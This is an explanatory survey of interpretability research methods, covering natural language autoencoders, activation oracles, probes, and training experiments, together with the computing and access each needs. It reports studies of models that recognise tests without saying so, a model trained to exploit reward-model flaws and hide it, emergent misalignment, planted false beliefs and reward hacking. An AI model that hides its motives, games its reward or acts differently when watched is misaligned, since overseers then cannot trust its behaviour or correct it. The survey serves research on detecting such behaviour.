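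Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of 16 per cent in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The rate was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, and below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rates above 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

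The researchers could not observe the model's actual belief, so they changed conditions that should affect it. Steering the activations towards awareness of testing raised the measured rate in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within the noise.

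Šekrst and Geld object that an activation pattern for artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes in the same way. This is a good objection, because the results show that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use, but not that it amounts to a belief about being tested. The percentages also depend on the arbitrary rule of one positive in 50 tokens. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed in its written output, because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage and the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it. Comparisons between evaluations are therefore more reliable than any single rate.

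In a separate experiment, an AI agent had to discover the motive behind a model's odd behaviour, which the researchers already knew. Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. With natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer often mentioned individual quirks but not the motive.

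### Activation oracles

A natural language autoencoder gives a general description, which may not include what the researcher wants to know. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer specific questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and requests for the words before or after the tokens that produced the activations. Unlike an autoencoder, an oracle needs training questions with known answers.

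When tested on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, the oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracles identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best such method. Methods that only exchanged text with the model did at least as well as the oracles on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

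An oracle might succeed by reconstructing the original text from the activations and reasoning about that text, without learning anything about the model's own processing. Researchers call this text inversion. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then prompted them with only a person's name. The oracles had never seen these facts, and the prompt did not contain them. On open-weight models, the oracles answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained oracle, so they extracted a little of what the models had learned.

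Natural language autoencoders can also work on fine-tuned models they were not trained on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of four models. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), unmodified verbalizers named the secret words of twelve fine-tuned models at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions.

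Oracles often give false or vague answers, and they don't indicate how confident they are. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced both problems with better training questions and activations from several layers. They also found that asking repeatedly helps identify correct answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. In the 19.4 per cent of cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3 per cent of the time.

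A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may make a plausible guess. A verbalizer that mentions Russian unprompted is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction.

### Whether a fluent description is faithful

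A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information for the reconstructor to recover much of the activation, but not that the description is true. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "singular subject" whenever an activation came from a sentence with a plural subject, and "plural subject" when the subject was singular. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to reverse the two, and could then reconstruct the activations perfectly even though every description was false.

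Such a complete reversal is unlikely when training starts from sensible summaries and penalises changes in style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their parts. These changes did little harm to the reconstructions, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. But a paraphrase of a false description is still false, so this check would not detect the reversal in the example, whereas an independent reconstructor that had learned from correct descriptions would. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes between the score given by the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and the score given by an independent one.

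Mistakes about details are more likely, because a detail may account for so little of the variation in an activation that leaving it out barely affects the reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their verbalizers made a substantial number of false claims about the text, and that further training did not reduce the rate. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

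*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this limit on one publicly released autoencoder, using the reconstructor to measure how well different descriptions matched an activation. The activation's own description matched better than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another model then changed a single claim in the correct description, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright". The original matched better than the altered version only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than chance given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points.

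The experiment shows that a reconstructor can identify the right activation every time and still be bad at distinguishing individual true claims from false ones. It doesn't establish how often the descriptions are false, because Denamganaï assumed that every original description was true. Verbalizers often get details wrong, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50 per cent.

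Readers can catch a description's false claims about the text by checking the text itself, but testing claims about the model's plans or beliefs requires an intervention. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions of its activations at the line break suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

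That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may just have made the word more likely. In a second experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, and the model gave odd numbers more often than after steering in a random direction. This is better evidence, because the edit did not name the new answer. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but argue that it could represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

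### When a probe is the better tool

A plain probe is usually the better choice when the researcher already knows what to detect and has labelled examples. Bauer and colleagues gave their oracles extra training on specific tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. A probe's errors are easy to measure, while an oracle's answers may be harder to evaluate. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle was right only 50 per cent of the time because it nearly always answered "No", although its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

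Probes are also much better suited to continuous monitoring, because a linear probe computes one weighted sum for each activation, while a verbalizer writes about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The spam results of Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that a probe may be usable even when the misbehaviour is rare.

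Descriptions are more useful at the start of an investigation, when nobody knows which property to label. For the Russian replies, a researcher could read descriptions of the activations from a few transcripts, hypothesize that the model has misjudged the user's native language, and collect labelled conversations to test this. A probe trained on those conversations could then check thousands more.

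## Experiments that train the model

Anthropic found training examples that could explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian. To show that these examples caused the problem, researchers would have to train the model again without them and see whether it stopped. Probes and interventions can't show this because they start from weights that have already been trained.

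A training experiment changes one thing, such as the data, the objective or the amount of text the model sees at once, and keeps everything else the same. The researcher also trains a comparison model without the change, and repeats both runs with several random seeds. Then

effect = average score with the change − average score without it.

The score can describe the model's behaviour or its activations. Suppose the score is the percentage of harmful answers, and three seeds give 10, 18 and 14 with the change and 8, 12 and 16 without it. The averages are 14 and 12, but the differences for the individual seeds are 2, 6 and −2, so the effect could easily be due to chance. Scores of 32, 36 and 34 with the change would be much stronger evidence of an effect.

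The choice of comparison matters as much as the number of seeds. Fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model, so comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original can't show which feature of the data caused the change. Ravichander and colleagues' tense experiment avoided this problem by using two sets of training data that differed only in tense.

Training experiments can show which part of the training produced a trait. They can also show whether a model needs a particular internal structure while learning, even if the trained model could work without it. Researchers who train a model to have a hidden trait know what the trait is, so they can use the model to score methods for detecting it.

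### Fine-tuning as a measurement

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also solves many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits extrapolates as Newtonian mechanics would. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of coordinates. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

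Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on small datasets for new tasks, then looked at its answers to questions outside those datasets. Many rules fit a small dataset, so the rule a model follows after fine-tuning reveals its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to learn from limited data. Ordinary probing would instead have tested the activations for quantities such as the planets' masses and velocities.

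The method is easiest to follow for Othello, where different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model to predict the labels of 100 move sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and tested the resulting models on other sequences. If a model learns new tasks in terms of the board, it should give the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board, and often give different predictions for sequences that lead to different boards. Both tests are needed because a model that always predicts 1 would pass the first. On each test, an uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

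After fine-tuning on 100 examples, a transformer pretrained on Othello games scored 0.703 for sequences with the same board and 0.624 for sequences with different boards. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843 after the same fine-tuning. By this measure, learning to predict legal moves had not biased the model towards the board. However, the scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples, the pretrained transformer scored 0.578 and 0.853, so comparing it with one that started from random weights is more informative than either score by itself.

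This is compatible with the edits to Othello-GPT's board, which show that a network uses the board to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new. Their transformer was worse at separating boards with the same legal moves (0.458) than boards with different legal moves (0.625). It seems to have grouped boards partly by what its original task required.

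Pretraining still helped. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network to judge which colour had more discs on the board, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a network that started from random weights. The networks with better inductive-bias scores also tended to do better on tasks of this kind.

For the orbits, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law is

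F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits the model's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a check, they repeated the search with a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search can recover the law from predictions that follow it.

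### Changing what the orbit model learns

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suspected that the training set-up caused the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token with a random initial embedding, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe on the trained embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this inaccurately would struggle to calculate distances and any force that depends on them.

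The researchers trained new transformers on a simplified problem with one planet and a fixed sun. The networks received coordinates as ordinary numbers, so they did not have to learn a map. Adding noise to the past positions during training taught the networks to recover from their own small errors, which otherwise built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers then varied how many past positions a network could see, and trained linear probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse.

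| Positions visible to the network | R² for force | R² for shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

A standard approximation in physics suggests why two positions favour the force:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration.

The network can compute the first two terms from its input with simple arithmetic, but it has to work out the acceleration, which depends on gravity at the current position. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve. The network that did this predicted more accurately, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise, but its activations were further from Newton's account.

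Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that the earlier failure was not a general limit of transformers. Since they changed the context length while keeping the task the same, it also gives good evidence that context length affects which quantities the network computes. It doesn't show that the two-position network would apply Newton's law to a new task, because they used linear probes rather than the fine-tuning test. An R² of about 0.9 is also less impressive here because the force depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input.

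### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also give a model a trait that nobody put in the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chatbots on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code must matter.

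Turner and colleagues produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared models fine-tuned on different data and found that nearly the same direction in the activations separated misaligned from aligned behaviour. The cosine between two models' directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, was above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut the share of its answers that were misaligned from 17 to 0.25 per cent. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90 and 78 per cent. But all the models had started from the same chatbot, so the shared direction may have come from that chatbot rather than from anything general about misalignment.

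Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences between the two sets of activations defined a small subspace of several directions. He then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing this subspace from its activations at every step. Across three seeds and 2,100 answers, the rate of misalignment was 0.0 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent after normal fine-tuning. When he removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions instead, the rate was 27.5 per cent.

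The timing of the removal made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, the rate fell by only 36 per cent of its original value. The model may have learned other ways to produce the behaviour by then, or removal may be a weaker intervention at this stage. Testing only the finished model would have missed how important the subspace was during training. Adding the subspace to the original chatbot, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

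However, removing the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning to give the harmful advice in its training data. Nadaf acknowledges that he may have removed the ability to represent a bad character at all, rather than something specific to broad misalignment. The random subspace may also have carried much less of the model's normal activity, which would make it a weak control. Nadaf also didn't reproduce the most important comparison in Betley and colleagues' study. His model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on flawed code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time when the same code was presented as educational. The experiment is good evidence that this chatbot already had activations that could produce the behaviour, but it doesn't explain why intent mattered in the original study.

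Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also link emergent misalignment to the model's state before fine-tuning. They recorded a chatbot's activations on test questions, then fine-tuned it on narrow data. The earlier activations predicted how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This is a correlation, but it may help explain why misalignment is common on some questions and rare on others.

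Models that share a direction may use different components to produce it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on one of Turner and colleagues' datasets. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's output moved the original model towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the same heads' outputs from the original model.

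| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, and the replacements didn't make the answers less coherent. Haseeb and Tahir also moved the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, this restored 59 to 119 per cent of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers, so the heads seem to function similarly in all three copies.

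The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each per condition. The overlap between the rankings is less surprising given that all the top heads were in the six layers just below the one where the researchers measured the direction. Still, in every copy, replacing the selected heads reduced misalignment more than any of ten random replacements did. This is fairly strong evidence that these heads contribute to the behaviour. Much of the misalignment remained in the medical copy, so other components must contribute there too.

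### Implanted facts

Training can also change what a model treats as true. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as news stories and textbook passages, written as if a false statement were true. They tested whether the models used the statement in related reasoning, still asserted it when challenged, and represented it internally like genuine knowledge, as measured by linear probes.

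The documents often produced a false belief that passed all three tests. Stating the falsehood in a prompt or editing selected weights directly did not implant it as deeply. But when the falsehood contradicted basic knowledge about the world, the belief was fragile, and probes could distinguish it from real knowledge.

Training a model on thousands of documents that assert a falsehood helps show whether a probe detects truth or the model's beliefs. If the probe then classifies the falsehood as true, it can't be detecting facts about the world. It could be detecting what the model believes, or only how probable the statement is as text, which the training would also raise. A model fine-tuned on documents that repeat the statement only to deny it would be a useful comparison.

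### A model that marks when it recognises a test

Earlier probes for evaluation awareness lacked reliable labels. A dataset of test questions doesn't show whether the model recognised a particular question as a test, and asking the model changes the situation. The model's written reasoning can also be misleading. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models after a conversation whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5 per cent. Without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

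Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* and describe a model they trained to provide the missing labels. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about the X100 series, a fictional family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. The fine-tuned model learned to do the same, but it also discussed the symbol and the possibility of a test in its written reasoning. The researchers therefore had another model edit out these discussions, and trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the edited versions while keeping the symbol in its answers.

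They checked the symbol by changing the system prompt's description of the situation. In the table, the prompt always identifies the model as part of the X100 series. BBH is a set of reasoning problems, WildChat contains real conversations with users, and the other two sets contain prompts for studying evaluation awareness. The last column gives the best probe's AUROC for predicting, just before the model began its reasoning, whether the symbol would appear.

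| Prompts | Symbol appears | Told that it is a test | Told that it is not a test | AUROC of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 0.850 |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 0.794 |
| Triggers | 4.8% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.527 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 70.8% | 0.3% | 0.512 |

Telling the model about a test clearly affects whether it produces the symbol. When it isn't told, the model seems to rely mainly on signs of an exam question, such as a required answer format. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original Qwen model had described as test questions, but not on those where it had suspected that someone was examining its behaviour. It was also rare in tests where the model acted as an agent, even when the prompt announced a test. The labels therefore cover one kind of evaluation awareness much better than others.

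Donnelly and colleagues scored ten linear probes, none of which they had trained on the symbol. They had trained some on prompts that stated whether the user was an evaluator, and others on the original model's reasoning about tests. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across the four sets of prompts. This is probably too high, because it is the best of ten probes at the most favourable position. On BBH, a single word at the start of the prompt predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so a good score there doesn't require awareness of a test. Without BBH, the median for the best probe would be 0.527. With their best settings, the J-lens reached a median of 0.717 over the four sets and activation oracles reached 0.632.

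One of the directions worked much better for steering than for detection. Pushing the activations along it raised the rate of the symbol on WildChat from 14.8 to 37.5 per cent, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to 0.9 per cent. As a probe on the same conversations, the direction had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. A researcher who tested it only by steering might have wrongly trusted it as a monitor.

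### Training histories

Biderman and colleagues (2023) trained Pythia models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. Researchers can therefore tell exactly what text a model had been trained on at any checkpoint, and can resume training from that checkpoint with different data.

Biderman and colleagues used this to study gender stereotypes. They restarted several models from a checkpoint near the end of training and replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7 per cent of the training data, or the last 21 per cent in another run. They compared these models with the originals, which had continued from the same checkpoints on unchanged text. The altered models scored lower on tests of gender stereotypes, so even a late change in the data can affect this behaviour. But the swap made feminine pronouns more common in all contexts, so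 the models may have become more likely to write "she" in general without weakening their associations between particular jobs and genders.

Checkpoints from an unaltered training run show only the order in which things happen. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen and colleagues followed BERT models through training and found a short period in which certain attention heads began to link grammatically related words. The loss fell sharply at the same time, and the models then improved on tests of grammar. This order suggests that the attention pattern made the later improvement possible, but both could also have resulted from something else the models learned in that period.

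To test whether models need this attention pattern to learn grammar, Chen and colleagues trained new models with a penalty on it. Models penalized throughout training did not develop the same grammatical abilities, which supports the idea that the pattern is necessary. This result is not conclusive, because the penalty may also have discouraged other useful kinds of attention. Models penalized only briefly, early in training, ended up better than those trained normally. Chen and colleagues concluded that the pattern competes with other useful things a model could learn, which they could not have discovered by blocking attention heads in a finished BERT.

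Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used checkpoints to compare what a model's activations contain with what the model can report about them. They studied OLMo 3 models, whose developers have released weights from every stage of training. As the model read nine numbered sentences, the researchers added a vector to its activations for one of them, then asked it which sentence they had altered. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activations at the last token. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

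| Checkpoint of the 32-billion-weight model | Probe correct | Model's answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A probe could easily extract the information long before the model could report it. At step 0, before any training, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In other networks with random weights, a probe could locate the change better than chance 256 tokens after the last sentence. Attention evidently carries some trace of such a large disturbance to later tokens whatever the weights are.

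A model that names the right sentence may therefore only be using an obvious signal that reaches its last token, which is much less than a general ability to inspect its own computation. Rubin and colleagues added a vector four times as long as a typical activation, and they chose these settings after seeing the results of a wider search. When they added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model was right only 37.7 per cent of the time and the probe was right 83.1 per cent of the time. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on 288 labelled examples while the model received none. Their three seeds varied the sentences and the vectors but not OLMo's training, so another training run might follow a different timetable.

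### Whether planted traits are easier to read

The main objection to model organisms is that a trait planted by narrow fine-tuning may be much easier to find than one that develops naturally. A detection method could then work on model organisms but miss traits that developed naturally.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a model's activations can show what it was fine-tuned on. The researchers ran the same unrelated text through each model before and after fine-tuning and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They could tell what the fine-tuning had been about from the differences at the first few tokens alone. When they added these differences to a model's activations, it wrote text resembling the fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results was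 much better at identifying the subject of the training than one that could only question the model. The traces appeared in several kinds of model, including those with implanted facts, those with emergent misalignment and those trained to keep a word secret.

A simple case shows which experiments this affects most. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector u to every activation, so that an activation a becomes a + u. Subtracting the original model's activation gives u, which reveals the subject of the training even on text that has nothing to do with it. Tests in which a researcher has to discover what a model was trained to do or hide may therefore be too easy. This is a serious concern for the secret-word tests of activation oracles. But for two texts in the same fine-tuned model, the difference is

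(a₁ + u) − (a₂ + u) = a₁ − a₂,

so u disappears. A constant trace can't help a probe tell which prompts Donnelly and colleagues' model will mark as tests. It would not explain a good score on that task, and the probes in fact did badly.

Changing the training data can also reduce the traces. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting, because the fine-tuning data all concern one subject. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text largely removed them, although the researchers caution that some may remain. A second organism, fine-tuned on harmless data in the same format, would show how much of a detector's success depends on the format alone. In a limited check of this kind, Haseeb and Tahir found that replacing the heads they had selected in the medical model barely changed the answer preferences of a model trained on good medical advice.

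Another reply is that a method's failure on an organism is informative even if the organism is unrealistic. Donnelly and colleagues describe their model as an easy case in several respects, since it relies on obvious cues and reveals its judgement with a symbol, yet no method they tried was reliable. Cooney and colleagues' deception probes also did worse on lies that models were trained to tell than on lies they were prompted to tell. Planted traits, then, aren't always easy to detect. But a detector that fails on an organism might still work on an ordinary model. Donnelly and colleagues built their probes on the original Qwen model, and the later training may have changed the activations enough to make the probes less accurate.

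Some of what researchers find in a fine-tuned model may come from its ordinary training. The fine-tuning data for emergent misalignment contained bad code or bad advice, and nothing about dictators. Nadaf produced similar behaviour in a chatbot without fine-tuning it, using directions he had found beforehand. The narrow training may have strengthened something already in the model, in which case researchers can also learn about ordinary models from the organism.

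Detectors still need to be tested on traits that nobody planted. The reward hacking that Goodfire reported in leading open-weight models is one candidate, because a researcher can often confirm from the code that a model has cheated. Evaluation awareness is harder to test this way, because an ordinary model doesn't write a symbol to mark the prompts it recognised as evaluations.

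## What access and computing each experiment needs

Goodfire could look for reward hacking inside leading open-weight models because anyone can download them. Anthropic could record the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 because it owns the model, but others would need its permission. What a researcher can learn about a model depends on what its developer allows and, for large open-weight models, on how much computing the researcher has.

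### Matching experiments to access

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) divide access into five categories: sampling (sending text and receiving output), fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying them, and having background information or materials such as the training data. They split these into 19 narrower forms and checked which ones OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered through their commercial services in August 2023. The table merges some of these forms and matches them to the experiments in earlier sections.

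| Access | Experiments it makes possible | Offered in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Behavioural tests, such as whether a model writes "is" or "are" | By all three |
| Token probabilities | Measuring how strongly a model prefers "are"; detecting lies from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | By OpenAI, for the five likeliest tokens |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Model organisms; emergent misalignment | By OpenAI, for base GPT-3 models |
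| Reading activations | Probes; activation oracles | No |
| Changing activations | Erasure, steering and patching | No |
| Gradients | Estimating the effects of many patches at once | No |
| Weights | The logit lens; fine-tuning with a new objective; everything above, on the researcher's own machine | No |
| Training data | Tracing a behaviour to particular examples, as with Claude's replies in Russian | No |
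| Checkpoints | Finding out when a model learned something | No |

Fine-tuning through a service is enough for only some training experiments. A researcher could use it to train a model on bad medical advice, but not to repeat Nadaf's experiment, which removed a subspace from the activations at every training step. Researchers who train their own small network, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT, don't need anyone's permission.

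Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the model's exact activation values. The developer could run the researcher's code on its own servers and return only the probe's scores. Similarly, a researcher could set part of a model's activations to zero and observe the output without knowing the original values.

Commercial services have since expanded the kinds of access in the upper rows of the table. Harrington and Vermeulen's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that many developers offered both sampling and fine-tuning, but that leading developers did not share their training data. Access in the lower rows changed much less. As of January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried full access to the internals of a closed model (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI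 Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). They relied on public information, so they may have missed confidential arrangements.

### What researchers said they needed

Bucknall and Trager studied researchers' needs by interviewing 12 researchers and recording what access was used in each of 66 papers. To select the papers, they collected safety papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, added papers that cited these, and filtered the results for relevance.

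Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used only models that the researchers' own organisation had built, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, relied on a commercial service alone. The sample started from the publications of five organisations, so it probably overstates how much safety research happens inside companies.

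Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access influenced which projects they took on. One explained that studying how a model responds to fine-tuning requires a practical way to fine-tune it. Eight complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager cite a study of the effect of training a model to follow instructions. The researchers decided against comparing OpenAI's InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether this training was the only difference between the two, so the comparison might not have isolated its effect.

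Interpretability needed the most access and behavioural tests the least. Yet Bucknall and Trager left reading and changing internals out of the research service they recommended, because internals are sensitive and the methods were immature. One interviewee said that no interpretability technique was practical for the largest models. The concern about sensitivity remains, but the immaturity of the methods is a much weaker reason now that Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini and Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6.

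### What the computing costs

Open weights remove the need for permission, but the researcher then has to run the model. Training a probe is cheap, running a very large model is not, and retraining one costs far more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion weights, shows how large the differences are. At two bytes per weight, it takes up

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB.

The processors researchers use for large models often have 80 GB of memory each, so the weights alone need at least eleven processors. A typical server holds eight, so the model needs two servers. Storing each weight in one byte would halve the memory required and fit the model on a single server. However, the rounding slightly changes the activations, so the researcher would have to check that it doesn't affect the results.

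Full fine-tuning needs much more memory. A common method stores each weight (2 bytes), its gradient (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes), and running averages of the gradient and of its square (4 bytes each). That makes 16 bytes per weight:

405 billion × 16 bytes = 6.48 TB.

The same arithmetic gives these minimum requirements for models of other sizes. The text being processed needs additional memory.

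| Weights in the model | Memory to run it | 80 GB processors | Memory for full fine-tuning | 80 GB processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (Pythia-1b) | 2 GB | 1 | 16 GB | 1 |
| 8 billion (Llama 3.1 8B) | 16 GB | 1 | 128 GB | 2 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3 70B) | 140 GB | 2 | 1.12 TB | 14 |
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1 405B) | 810 GB | 11 | 6.48 TB | 81 |

Researchers can save most of the extra memory by freezing the original weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the thin matrices B and A. A matrix W with 16,384 rows and columns has about 268 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have 524,288 entries, or about 0.2 per cent as many. The frozen weights still take up 810 GB, but the gradients and running averages need much less memory. However, training can make only a restricted kind of change to each matrix.

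Activations take up little space if the researcher saves only the ones a probe needs. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 numbers per token. Saving the last token of 10,000 texts at one layer takes

10,000 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 330 MB,

which fits easily on a laptop. If the texts averaged 500 tokens, saving every token at all 126 layers would take about 20 TB.

The number of arithmetic operations shows where the effort goes. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 810 billion per token for this one. Processing 10,000 texts of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Logistic regression needs about four operations per coordinate for each example, two for the score and two for the gradient. Even 1,000 passes over all 10,000 activations would take

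4 × 16,384 × 10,000 × 1,000 ≈ 660 billion operations,

which is fewer than the model needs for a single token. Once the activations exist, the researcher can try many probes at almost no cost.

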